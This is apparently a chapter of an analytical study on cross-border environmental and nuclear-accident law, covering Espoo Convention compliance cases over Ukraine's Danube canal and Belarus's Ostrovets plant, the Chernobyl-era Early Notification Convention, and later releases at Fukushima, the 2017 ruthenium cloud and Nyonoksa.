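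The parties met in Bucharest in May 2008 and declared Ukraine in breach of five articles. They also issued a caution, a formal warning with no penalty attached, which the treaty's compliance procedure does not expressly mention. The caution would take effect on 31 October unless Ukraine stopped the works, repealed the December decision and took steps to comply.

Ukraine repealed the decision on 11 June, three weeks after the meeting. According to UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifteenth session* (2008), Ukraine's delegation told the Committee in October that construction and maintenance were continuing on the first phase. The Committee believed that the parties had meant to include all the works, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that Ukraine could have read it as covering only the second phase. It decided that the caution should not take effect.

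Full-scale work began in 2010, and at three later meetings the parties found that Ukraine had still not brought the project fully into line with the treaty. In December 2020 they declared that the 2008 caution was still in effect and called the continued dredging a further breach. *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* dates the caution's effect from 31 October 2008, which is hard to reconcile with the Committee's decision that same week.

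Ukraine has finished the canal and has since planned to rebuild parts of it, this time following more of the procedure. It signed an agreement with Romania in November 2022 and sent assessment documents for the reconstruction in May 2023, and by late June Romania had consulted its public. In September, according to UNECE, the Committee acknowledged these steps and the difficulties of the war but still considered Ukraine in breach. That December, Ukraine's environment minister, Ruslan Strilets, announced that the two countries had resolved their dispute (Fornusek 2023, *Minister*, Kyiv Independent).

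### What changed in Ukraine

The procedure produced an independent study of the delta that Ukraine would probably not have commissioned. It also led Ukraine to repeal a government decision and notify Romania again about the second phase. By 2020 Ukraine had assessed the environmental damage and drafted a plan to reduce and compensate for it.

The most lasting change was to Ukrainian law. The Committee had found Ukraine's rules so complicated that it was hard to tell which of several approvals counted as the final decision. Ukraine passed a new law on environmental impact assessment in October 2016, revised it in 2017 and added a law on the assessment of plans and programmes in 2018.

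The Espoo Convention was only partly responsible for this. The parties to the Aarhus Convention had found Ukraine in breach over the same canal in 2005 and later issued three cautions of their own. Ukraine also risked losing its special rights and privileges under that treaty. The European Union paid for a review of Ukraine's legislation.

None of this prevented Ukraine from completing the canal. According to the chapter, the treaty bodies concentrated on whether Ukraine had followed the procedure and said much less about whether the canal was compatible with the purposes of the treaties. Romania got better information and a better process, but most of it came after the dredging.

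### Ostrovets

Belarus considered 74 sites for its first nuclear power station, ruled out 20 at the start and eventually chose Ostrovets, near the Lithuanian border. It had an environmental assessment ready by July 2010.

Lithuania complained to the Implementation Committee in June 2011. According to The Baltic Course, its authorities said that the Lithuanian version of the assessment was poorly translated and lacked an analysis of alternative sites, and that Belarus had not taken account of the safety issues they had raised. They also wanted to know when Belarus would carry out seismic studies, and how the plant would affect groundwater, public health and the River Neris, which flows through Vilnius. *Lithuanian Foreign Ministry reminds that Belarus is not in compliance* shows that Lithuania was still sending Belarus these questions after the Committee had ruled.

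Belarus maintained that it had answered. An expert quoted by belarus-economy.by called Lithuania's claims unfounded and said Belarus had repeatedly written to the Lithuanian environment ministry and kept the treaty bodies informed.

In April 2013 the Committee accepted part of Belarus's case, finding no fault with its legal procedure for assessments or the content of its notification. But Belarus had chosen the site before informing Lithuania, according to the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *The Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee finds that Belarus breached the international convention*. The order matters because the site is what a neighbour most wants to influence in a nuclear project. The Committee asked Belarus to answer all of Lithuania's questions in detail and to let the Lithuanian public comment, and it asked both countries to report on their progress every year.

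The parties endorsed the findings in June 2014, when Belarus was already building the plant. They also asked Belarus to seek an independent assessment of the site from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) (Mitev, 2014, *Belarus Nuclear Plant In Non-Compliance With Espoo Convention*). In January 2017, Belarus hosted a five-day IAEA mission of four agency staff and two experts from France and Hungary. It presented the visit as carrying out the 2014 decision.

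The next ruling was due in June 2017, when the parties met in the Belarusian capital, Minsk, but they postponed the decision on Ostrovets and also failed to agree on Hinkley Point C. They voted on Ostrovets at a special session in Geneva on 7 February 2019. According to Charter 97's *Belarus Recognized As Offender Of ESPOO Convention When Constructing NPP*, they concluded that the Belarusian documents mentioned other sites and the criteria for choosing between them, but did "not provide sufficient information" to justify choosing Ostrovets.

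Belarus objected to both the ruling and the vote, as the state news agency BelTA reported in *The decision of Geneva Meeting undermined the credibility of the Espoo Convention* (2019). The foreign ministry argued that neither the treaty nor the Committee's rules define "sufficient", and that Belarus had not had a chance to comment on the claims against it. The environment ministry complained that the European Union had cast 28 votes as a bloc, whether or not all its members were present, and said that decisions taken without consensus would carry no weight.

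Belarus has a point that the standard is vague, since a government can't easily know in advance how much detail about rejected sites will satisfy the other parties. But Belarus could not have used fuller documents to rebut the 2013 finding that it chose the site before it told Lithuania.

The first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020. In December the parties reaffirmed the breach at a session organised by Lithuania. *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (2023), from Lithuania's Ministry of the Environment, reports that they did so again in December 2023, unanimously, and noted that Belarus had made insufficient progress. The unanimity makes it harder for Belarus to blame the finding on a European bloc. A separate decision that year found Belarusian law on assessments inconsistent with the treaty and recommended changes.

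Lithuania also acted outside the treaty by deciding to keep the plant's electricity out of its market. After the 2019 vote, it said it had proof of a violation of international law to support that decision, according to The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity*. The decision denied the plant nearby customers but did not stop it from running.

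The proceedings therefore achieved less at Ostrovets than on the Danube. They led to an outside review of the site, but only when construction was well advanced, and to annual reports that both countries were still filing in 2023. They did not change the plant's location or obviously delay it. *Hazardous installations outside the EU* (2026), a study of the dispute, likewise concludes that it showed the practical limits of cross-border assessment.

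### Whether consultation without a veto is empty

A sceptic would say these cases show that a duty to consult is of little use if the affected state can neither block the project nor have the source state punished. Ukraine and Belarus both finished their projects, and delay helped them. *International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* cites an argument that Ukraine helped to draw out the proceedings so that it could present other states with a finished canal.

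A veto would have created its own problems. Ukraine wanted the canal because the existing routes ran through Romania, so Romania had both a commercial and an environmental interest in stopping it. With a veto, Romania could have kept the shipping traffic by refusing consent, however careful Ukraine's plans were.

It is also unclear whether a binding judgment would have worked better. The same chapter compares the canal with a dispute over dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its part, citing environmental dangers, and Czechoslovakia diverted the river on its own territory. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that the treaty was still in force and told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate a solution in good faith. Almost 25 years later they had not found one, which shows that a binding judgment does not guarantee a result.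 The comparison is imperfect, however, because the Court left the terms of a settlement to the two governments, and a more specific order might have achieved more.

Defenders of the procedure argue that it works by exposing a state's conduct to other governments, whose good opinion the state wants. Ukraine's behaviour in 2008 fits this account quite well. Its deputy prime minister wrote to UNECE on the day the Bucharest meeting opened, offering to reconsider the project and inviting the Committee to visit the site. The repeal followed within weeks. But exposure did not stop Ukraine from resuming full-scale work two years later.

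Belarus responded to similar pressure by questioning whether the vote was legitimate. Ukraine may have responded differently because it wanted more from the other parties, including the legal and financial help it received, but two cases are too few to establish this.

Exposure also requires the other governments to agree, and they often do not. They could not adopt a decision in Minsk in 2017. The European Union's members had no common position on the compliance decisions and voted individually in December 2024, when the parties resumed a session they had been unable to close the year before, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2024).

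The sceptics' conclusion is too strong, because the procedure did change Ukraine's laws and its later dealings with Romania. But they are right about the projects themselves, because in both cases the affected state got its ruling too late to influence the decision it cared about most.

A compulsory pause would address that problem better than a veto. The Committee thought that Ukraine should have stopped when Romania asked for an inquiry in August 2004, three months into the work. If the treaty had clearly required this, and the commission had reported within its normal two months, Romania would have had the experts' opinion while much of the canal was still undug. Uruguay's river treaty with Argentina imposed such a pause in *Pulp Mills*. An affected state could still demand inquiries merely to cause delay, but a firm time limit would keep the burden on the source state small.

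## Chernobyl and the Early Notification Convention

A government that fails to consult its neighbours about a canal has months or years to correct the mistake, but after a nuclear accident the neighbours may have only a day or two before the fallout arrives. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986, the Soviet Union told no other country until Swedish instruments had picked up the radioactivity. The Early Notification Convention came into force six months and a day after the explosion. It is short and nearly every nuclear state has joined it, but it lets the source state judge whether an accident is serious enough to report.

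### The first three days

The explosion happened at 1.24 am on Saturday 26 April, during an experiment with the plant's emergency power supply, according to GlobalSpec's *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*. The plant's managers at first told their superiors that the reactor was intact. A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, arrived that evening and soon realised that the managers were wrong. On Sunday afternoon, buses evacuated almost 50,000 people from Pripyat, the town beside the plant. By then the Soviet leadership knew that the release was dangerous to people kilometres away, but it warned no other government.

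That same Sunday, rain fell on parts of Sweden while the wind blew from the south-east. On Monday morning an employee's shoes set off a radiation detector at Forsmark, a nuclear power station about 150 kilometres north of Stockholm. Kyiv Post's *The discovery* gives the time of the alarm as half past seven, while a timeline from the Laka Foundation gives it as nine. The managers suspected that their own plant was the source and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. Checks then showed that all three reactors were clean.

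At midday, five employees of the Swedish nuclear inspectorate met and had an hour to find the cause. One of them recalled in Nuclear Engineering International that they phoned other Swedish nuclear sites and learned that those were also contaminated, though less heavily. Those sites were west of Forsmark, so the radioactivity had probably come on an easterly wind. Laboratory analysis of the isotopes ruled out a ship's reactor. Finland was reporting similar readings.

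Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow that afternoon whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials said they knew of none. At about nine in the evening, Moscow time, some 67 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. It admitted an accident at Chernobyl and damage to a reactor, but did not give the date or mention a radioactive release. Energia.gr's *How Sweden alerted the world about the danger of the Chernobyl disaster* credits Forsmark, 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl, with a crucial part in forcing the disclosure. Someone else in Europe would have noticed the fallout before long, but how soon depended on the weather and on who was measuring radiation.

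Some protective measures lose much of their value within days. Iodine tablets stop the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, but they work best if people take them before exposure or within a few hours of it. Farmers can keep radioactive iodine out of milk by keeping cows off contaminated grass, but only if they know fallout is coming. Poland detected the radioactivity with its own instruments on 28 April and began handing out iodine the next day, eventually to more than ten million children. A warning on 26 April, the day of the accident, would have given it two more days to prepare. Restrictions on contaminated food depended less on an early warning, since governments could still test produce and withdraw it weeks later.

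### What the Soviet Union owed its neighbours

In April 1986 no general treaty required a government to report a nuclear accident to other states. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had signed an agreement in 1963 to help each other after radiation accidents, and several pairs of European states had agreed since 1977 to notify each other quickly, according to Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*. The IAEA had also published non-binding guidelines on which events to report and what information to exchange.

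That left customary law, including the duty to warn from *Corfu Channel*, which seems to apply to a radioactive cloud as much as to a minefield. But governments disagreed about how much custom required. Their statements appear in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the record of the talks that produced the treaty. The Australian expert described the new treaty as building on existing principles, including a customary duty to notify. The Swedish expert said it would create binding obligations of a kind that no earlier multilateral agreement had contained.

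Australia was probably right that some duty to warn already existed. But customary law did not specify who should send the warning, to whom, or what it should contain, so a government could deny having broken the duty. No state brought a claim against the Soviet Union. Some may have held back because they had reactors of their own and did not want to set a precedent.

### Why the treaty came so quickly

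Australia proposed negotiations in early May, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system for the safe development of nuclear power. The IAEA's Board of Governors decided on 21 May to convene a drafting group. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two texts, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. The IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September. About 50 states signed the notification treaty that day, with Shcherbina signing for the Soviet Union.

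The experts built on earlier work. Austria had pressed the IAEA in 1979 to pay more attention to the cross-border effects of nuclear plants, the United States had proposed agreements in 1981, and expert groups had begun drafting the guidelines in 1982. According to the American expert, governments had not been ready to turn such ideas into treaties until the previous few months. The IAEA's staff prepared the first drafts, which the Australian expert called invaluable.

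Public opinion also put pressure on governments that wanted to keep building reactors. The Italian expert told the meeting that it would be difficult and inadvisable to go on developing nuclear power without the public's support. The Soviet Union had another reason to cooperate, since helping to write the treaty let it answer criticism of its silence without admitting that it had broken any law.

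The subject was also narrow. The treaty sets no safety standards for reactors and does not make a source state pay for damage abroad. Austria regretted that responsibility for damage was left out, and Luxembourg considered the omission so serious that it was unlikely to sign the companion treaty on assistance. If the experts had tried to settle compensation that summer, they would almost certainly have needed more than four weeks.

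Finally, the treaty needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a signature counted as consent unless the state made it subject to ratification. The Argentine expert found the low number worrying. The United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) shows that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway bound themselves by signing on the first day, which brought the treaty into force on 27 October. Of the three, only Czechoslovakia had nuclear power stations. The Espoo Convention took six and a half years to enter into force after signature.

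The drafters let states apply the convention provisionally before ratifying it, because a treaty that bound only one country with power reactors would not have helped much in another Chernobyl. Twelve states did so when they signed, including the Soviet Union, China, the United Kingdom and both German states. The Soviet Union ratified in December 1986, before the other four states that then officially had nuclear weapons. The United States ratified in 1988, France in 1989 and the United Kingdom in 1990.

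### What a state must report

Under article 1, the duty to notify arises when an accident meets four conditions:

1. It involves a listed facility or activity that belongs to the state, or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control.
2. Radioactive material has escaped or is likely to.
3. The release has crossed an international boundary or may do so.
4. The release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

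The list covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", including those on warships and in orbit as well as in power stations. It also covers fuel factories, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive sources used in medicine, industry and research. The words "may" and "could" set a lower threshold than the Espoo Convention's "likely", so a government could not justify failing to notify its neighbours by arguing that the fallout would probably miss them.

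Once the duty arises, the source state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that is or may be physically affected what has happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must then "promptly" give them whatever information it has that could help limit the harm: the cause and likely course of the accident; the amount, composition and height of the release; the weather; monitoring results; and any protective measures taken or planned outside the site. It must keep adding to this information as the emergency develops.

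Splitting the information this way is sensible, because a government that had to wait for good measurements before sending anything would warn others too late. It also means that not knowing the cause or size of an accident is no excuse for delaying the first message.

The IAEA immediately forwards the first message to all parties, its member states and any other state that may be affected. It gives the more detailed information only to parties, member states and relevant international organisations that ask for it. As the Argentine expert pointed out, an affected state that had joined neither the treaty nor the IAEA might therefore hear from the IAEA about an accident but not get the details it needed to protect its people.

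Each party must name a point of contact available around the clock. An affected state can ask for more information or for consultations, and the source state must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". These consultations are about limiting the harm from an accident that has already happened, unlike those under the Espoo Convention.

If a state with no nuclear activities borders a nuclear state outside the treaty, it can ask the IAEA to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system for it, in case its neighbour does not report an accident. But the treaty does not require a state that detects foreign fallout to tell anyone, although the world learned of Chernobyl from such a report. Argentina complained that the meeting had dropped an article under which affected states would have sent their measurements to the IAEA for distribution. Others had objected that two sets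 of information about the same accident might overlap.

### A trigger without a number

The treaty does not define "radiological safety significance" or set a dose or quantity of radioactive material above which a state must notify. It requires notification "forthwith" but sets no limit in hours. The Dutch expert noted that the source state would be the first to judge whether a release was significant and how likely it was to affect anyone else, both of which would be uncertain. Canada, Portugal, Luxembourg and Austria also wanted a clearer threshold.

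The Swiss expert was concerned because European governments had interpreted the same international radiation guidelines very differently after Chernobyl, and would presumably disagree about what was "significant" in the next accident too. Switzerland asked that the IAEA define the term together with the World Health Organization.

Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed that a state also be required to notify whenever an accident led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Some experts objected that this went beyond what the Board had asked them to draft. Italy refused to join the consensus on article 1, and when it ratified the convention in 1990, it declared that states should report every accident, even one with purely domestic effects.

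The American expert defended the adopted text by arguing that it made one state clearly responsible for reporting, the one that would know most about the accident. In a crisis, several governments reporting the same event could cause confusion. This is a good reason for putting the duty on the source state, but not for also letting that state decide what counts as significant.

Under the adopted text, the Soviet Union would have had to notify other states of the Chernobyl accident on the first day, since an open reactor was releasing radioactivity into the wind. But a government that wanted to stay silent could have said that it was still assessing whether the release would matter abroad. The rejected proposal would have required a warning once Pripyat was evacuated on 27 April, most of a day before the alarm at Forsmark, without anyone having to measure the release or predict the wind.

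The proposal would also have given a secretive government a reason to delay protecting its own citizens, since protecting them would have obliged it to alert other countries. The Austrian, Italian and Swiss draft reduced this risk by keeping a likely cross-border release as a separate ground for notification, so that delaying an evacuation would not have removed the duty to notify.

The Dutch expert accepted article 1 on the understanding that it already covered accidents serious enough to require large-scale off-site protective measures. The Australian expert urged states to presume in favour of notifying, and to treat sabotage and terrorist attacks as accidents. These statements may help a court interpret the text, but they are not part of it. France, by contrast, inferred that states had implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger their national security.

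### Nuclear weapons

The longest argument in Vienna was over whether the treaty should cover nuclear weapons. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed that it cover any nuclear accident with significant effects abroad, whatever its source. The United States was willing to include military reactors but not weapons or weapons tests. It cited national security, and said that accidents with weapons did not threaten public health enough to need detailed rules. Until the day before the final session, its delegation had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of weapons.

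India replied that if safety precautions made such accidents as unlikely as the nuclear powers claimed, those powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object. It also argued that merely reporting an accident would not reveal military secrets. The second argument is weaker, because the notice must give a location, and a warhead's location can itself be secret.

The compromise was article 3, under which states "may" give notice of other nuclear accidents. China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each declared that they would do so voluntarily. Several governments treated these promises as part of the bargain. When India ratified in 1988, it called the treaty seriously defective but said it was relying on the five states' assurances, which it considered as valid as other international commitments. The Government of the Netherlands' *Convention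 on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* records that the United Kingdom repeated its promise in writing when it ratified. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, made no such promise in their declarations.

### Membership and disputes

The treaty has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. They are 132 states and four international organisations: Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The states include all 31 that the agency lists as operating nuclear power plants. Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan joined in 2025. North Korea signed in 1986 and declared that it would apply the treaty provisionally, but has never ratified it.

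A state that thinks another has broken the treaty must first try to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means. If the dispute is not settled within a year, either side can take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice. A state may opt out of this second step when it joins, and more than 30 have done so, including China, France, India, Russia and the United States. Of the five states that promised to report weapons accidents, only the United Kingdom has accepted this step. The treaty also has no body like the Espoo Convention's Implementation Committee, so a state that fails to report an accident mainly risks embarrassment when other countries detect the fallout.

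### The machinery since 1986

The IAEA has developed many practical arrangements for applying this short convention. Since 2005, its Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna has received and passed on notices around the clock. Points of contact post messages on a protected website, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies, where their counterparts in other countries can read them. The IAEA reports that the national authorities responsible for the system also meet regularly to improve it.

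The IAEA first issued an operations manual in 1989 that explains how governments should fill in and send a notice. It uses the classes of emergency that nuclear operators already declare. The highest class, a general emergency, means that a release requiring protective measures off the site is under way or a serious risk. This gives officials something close to the trigger that the Netherlands had wanted in the treaty, although the manual cannot change what the treaty requires.

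The IAEA also runs exercises known as ConvEx. The simplest check whether points of contact answer, and the largest, held every few years, simulate a severe accident and test the whole system. They can reveal an unstaffed office or an outdated telephone number, but they are less informative about whether a government will report a real accident that embarrasses it, since nobody loses anything by reporting a simulated one.

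The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a stricter rule in December 1987. Under Council Decision 87/600/Euratom, a member state that decides to take widespread measures to protect its public from a radiological emergency must immediately tell the European Commission and the member states likely to be affected, and explain why. The rule applies whether the radioactivity comes from the state's own territory or from abroad. The other member states must then report the measures they take in response and the radiation levels they find, including in food and drinking water. These messages go through a system called ECURIE.

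The Community thus adopted much of what the experts in Vienna had rejected the year before: a trigger based on a government's own protective measures, and a duty on affected states to share their readings. Agreement was probably easier among twelve governments that already shared a nuclear treaty and a food market. If one member detected contaminated milk and did not report it, the others might import the milk.

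## Nuclear releases since 1986 and who was told

Governments wrote the Early Notification Convention with another Chernobyl in mind, but later accidents have tested it in other ways. Japan reported the Fukushima accident promptly in 2011 but gave its neighbours almost no warning of a deliberate discharge into the sea. A radioactive cloud crossed Europe in 2017, and no state has said it was the source. Russia argued in 2019 that the convention did not apply to an explosion at a military site.

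### What states report

States regularly tell the IAEA about nuclear incidents, apparently by choice in most cases. In the year to June 2024, member states shared information on 17 events through the agency's emergency portal, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2024). That total does not separate voluntary reports from notifications under article 2, the binding duty to notify. The agency does not seem to publish a count of these formal notifications, so it is unclear whether any state has ever made one. Japan's messages in 2011 are the most plausible candidates.

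Many of the voluntary reports concern events that threatened nobody abroad. The IAEA keeps a public list of incidents that states have rated on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Two recent entries, both at level 2, concern a British worker who inhaled a small amount of radioactive material and a French hospital radiographer whose body was contaminated. The British regulator reported its case more than nine months after the event. Reports like these help other regulators learn from mistakes, and a government loses very little by making them, so they are weak evidence of what it would do after an accident that could bring claims from its neighbours.

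### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and three of its reactors melted down. The Japanese government declared a nuclear emergency that evening and told the IAEA the same day. It had little reason to hesitate, because the disaster was already on television around the world and Japan needed foreign help.

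Japan provided details more slowly. Within days the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, said publicly that the agency needed better information, and flew to Tokyo to ask for it. On 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 kilometres from the plant, while Japan was evacuating people within 20 kilometres. The plant's operator, TEPCO, did not acknowledge that the fuel had melted until May. Some of the delay was due to ignorance, since nobody could look inside the reactors.

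Japan's neighbours complained most about a deliberate release. On 4 April TEPCO began discharging about 11,500 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the Pacific to free storage space for far more radioactive water. Japan briefed foreign diplomats in Tokyo only hours beforehand, and South Korea protested that it had not had proper notice. Yukio Edano, the chief cabinet secretary, conceded that Japan should perhaps have explained more to its neighbours.

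The discharge contained about 0.15 terabecquerels. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) An accidental leak in the same week put about 4,700 terabecquerels into the sea, so South Korea's grievance was more about procedure than harm. Japan could reasonably have argued that the discharge was too small to meet the convention's test of significance for another state. But TEPCO had planned the release, if only briefly, and a telephone call to Seoul beforehand would not have delayed it.

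Japan has since given much longer notice. In May 2011 the leaders of Japan, China and South Korea agreed to work on early notification. In April 2021 Japan announced that it would release treated water from the plant, and it had the IAEA review the plan before the release began in August 2023. China banned Japanese seafood anyway. Early notice may have reassured other governments, but it did not protect Japan from economic losses, and a government deciding whether to announce its own release could see that as a reason not to.

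After Fukushima, governments extended the IAEA's role in an emergency without amending the convention. As well as passing on messages, the agency would analyse an accident and predict its likely course. The IAEA's *Seventh Meeting of the Representatives of Competent Authorities* (2014) reports that an agency official told national authorities the results would be useful only if the source state supplied a critical set of technical data.

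Participants at the same meeting heard that basic communications were still unreliable three years after the accident. Between 20 and 30 per cent of national points of contact had never answered a message in any of the agency's exercises. A large exercise in 2013 showed little or no improvement since 2005 in how neighbouring states consulted each other about protective measures. Some officials, mostly from countries with highly developed nuclear programmes, questioned the value of national reports on emergency preparedness and pointed out that the convention did not require them.

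The notification system can work quickly when nobody has anything to hide. Just over an hour after a strong earthquake in Ishikawa Prefecture on 1 January 2024, the IAEA learned through its portal that six Japanese nuclear plants might have been affected, according to an account republished by Energy Jobline, a recruitment site. None of the plants had reported anything abnormal.

### The ruthenium cloud

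On 2 October 2017 a laboratory in Milan told colleagues elsewhere in Europe, through an informal network called the Ring of Five, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. This radioactive metal forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split, and monitoring stations do not normally detect it. Laboratories in five countries set up the network in the mid-1980s, and it now has members in 22. *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues, 2019) reports that colleagues in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway had also reported ruthenium by the end of the day.

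Monitoring stations eventually detected the cloud in 31 European countries, according to IRSN (2018), the French institute for radiation protection. Readings ranged from a few millionths of a becquerel per cubic metre of air to 0.176 becquerels, at Zimnicea in Romania. None of these levels was dangerous. IRSN calculates that an adult breathing air with one becquerel per cubic metre for a year would receive half the annual dose limit for the public. Two days at the Zimnicea level would therefore have given an adult about one two-thousandth of that limit.

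On 7 October the IAEA asked its 43 European member states to send their measurements and report any source they knew of. All of them sent measurements, but none declared an accident or said it knew of a source.

### How scientists traced the source

To look for the source of the ruthenium, IRSN treated each of 720 points on a grid over Europe and western Russia as a possible origin. For each point, the researchers used a computer model with wind and rain data to simulate how ruthenium would have spread, and calculated the release that best matched 368 measurements from 161 stations. They then compared how closely the results for each point fit the measurements.

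The best matches came from points between the Volga and the Urals, for which more than 40 per cent of the simulated concentrations were within a factor of two of the measured ones. The figure was about 30 per cent for the border between Russia and Ukraine and less than 20 per cent for western Europe. Because the readings varied by a factor of many thousands, 40 per cent is a better match than it may sound, and the comparison between places matters more than the score.

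The best-fitting release was between 100 and 300 terabecquerels, or 1 to 4 grams, of ruthenium-106. It lasted no more than 24 hours and happened between 25 and 28 September. However, Russian monitors recorded a small amount of ruthenium fallout at Kyshtym, in the southern Urals, on 23–24 September, before the estimated release dates.

The researchers could use the weather to identify a region but not a particular plant, so they also looked at what the cloud contained. A damaged reactor would have released iodine and caesium along with the ruthenium, but nobody found them. Their absence suggested a reprocessing plant, where workers dissolve spent reactor fuel to recover useful materials. If the solution overheats, ruthenium can turn into a gas and escape through filters that trap other radioactive substances.

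Some stations also detected traces of ruthenium-103, which loses half its radioactivity every 39 days. Enough remained to show that the fuel had left a reactor only about two years earlier. French plants normally wait seven to ten years before reprocessing fuel. Mayak, a large nuclear complex in the southern Urals, was due to use fuel about two years old to make a powerful radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. IRSN recommended investigating that work.

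### Russia's denials

On 9 October, the authorities in two Russian regions, Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk, ruled out a release. On 21 November, the national weather service, Roshydromet, disclosed that it had measured ruthenium-106 in the southern Urals in late September. Mayak immediately denied being the source. In December, Russian officials said the soil around Mayak contained no trace of ruthenium and suggested that the ruthenium came from a satellite's nuclear battery that had burned up in the atmosphere.

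Little evidence supported the satellite theory. Space agencies knew of no missing satellite. Mountain stations generally measured less ruthenium than nearby stations on lower ground, whereas debris falling from space should have produced the opposite. Most ruthenium-103 would also have decayed during any normal satellite's lifetime.

Russia's argument about soil was better. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* (Hopp, Zok and colleagues, 2020) reports that the deputy director of a Russian nuclear safety institute said a leak from Mayak would have left concentrations hundreds of thousands of times the norm around the plant. Roshydromet's bulletins recorded fallout of about 330 becquerels per square metre at Metlino, less than 20 kilometres from Mayak, which is roughly four times the level measured in Kraków. That is modest so close to the suspected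 source, which gives the Russian argument some weight, but it contradicts the claim that there was no trace.

The Russian figures also contradicted each other. IRSN took its data from Roshydromet's September and October bulletins. For the village of Argayash on 25–26 September, one bulletin gave about 16 becquerels per square metre and the other about 116. For Khudaiberdinski on 29–30 September, they gave about 25 and 231. The differences may have come from clerical errors, but foreign scientists depended on Russian institutions for readings near the plant and could not easily check them.

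In January 2018 the Russian safety institute invited experts from Germany, France, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom to join an inquiry. At its first meeting, in Moscow, the commission ruled out a satellite or a medical source and accepted that the release might have come from an accident during the processing of fuel about two years old, according to IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018). The commission put the release at about 100 terabecquerels. But Russia's nuclear regulator told it that inspections had found no incident between August and November at Mayak or at another nuclear site, in Dimitrovgrad. The commission met again in April and concluded that it had too little data to verify any explanation.

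Hopp and colleagues later compared the stable ruthenium isotopes on an air filter that was running in Vienna as the cloud passed with those on four filters from other periods between 2015 and 2018. The isotope proportions on the filter exposed to the cloud differed from those of natural ruthenium by tens of per cent. They matched spent fuel from a VVER, a Russian type of civilian power reactor, but not fuel used to make plutonium for weapons. Mayak routinely reprocesses fuel from one VVER model. The researchers considered Mayak the most likely source, and noted in June 2020 that no country had accepted responsibility.

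### What silence cost

Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the Early Notification Convention. Nobody outside Russia received a worrying dose, so the release may not have met the treaty's test of significance for another state. Hopp and colleagues describe the release as probably the largest accident of its kind in civilian reprocessing, so a threshold that excludes it is high. But the release arguably did meet the test, because the treaty covers releases that could be significant for another state. Operators who had just lost 100 terabecquerels or more in a day could hardly have been sure that the release would be harmless abroad.

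Russia had little to gain from an admission, which would have invited questions about safety at Mayak and perhaps claims for compensation. Denial carried little risk, since the convention gave other states no way to force the matter into court.

Within about five weeks, monitoring had allowed scientists outside Russia to publish much of what a notification would have contained: the substance, the approximate amount, the likely dates and the region. But a warning has to arrive before the cloud does, and most of the laboratories changed their air filters only once a week. The Zimnicea reading dates from 30 September, two days before the alert from Milan, so if the cloud had been dangerous, people in Romania would have breathed it before the alert. A much more radioactive cloud would probably have set off automatic alarms sooner, as the fallout from Chernobyl did at Forsmark.

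### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, Rosatom. Two days later the company said the accident involved "isotopic power sources". Analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and a Kremlin spokesman later appeared to confirm this, according to *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019).

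The IAEA contacted Russia, which replied that the convention did not apply because the site was not one of its "facilities for the peaceful use of nuclear energy". Russia also said that radiation in the region was at its natural level.

The first reason is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which covers military reactors. The University of Vienna (2019), which kept a log of the event, noted in late August that fission isotopes pointed to a reactor accident. If the device was only a radioisotope battery, Russia had a better case, since the treaty mentions such batteries only in space objects. But in 1986 the Soviet Union had promised to voluntarily report nuclear accidents outside the treaty's list.

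Russia's second reason was stronger, because no foreign government reported dangerous fallout, and Russia could have relied on it alone. But Russia also claimed that the convention did not cover military facilities, an interpretation that would exempt every naval reactor.

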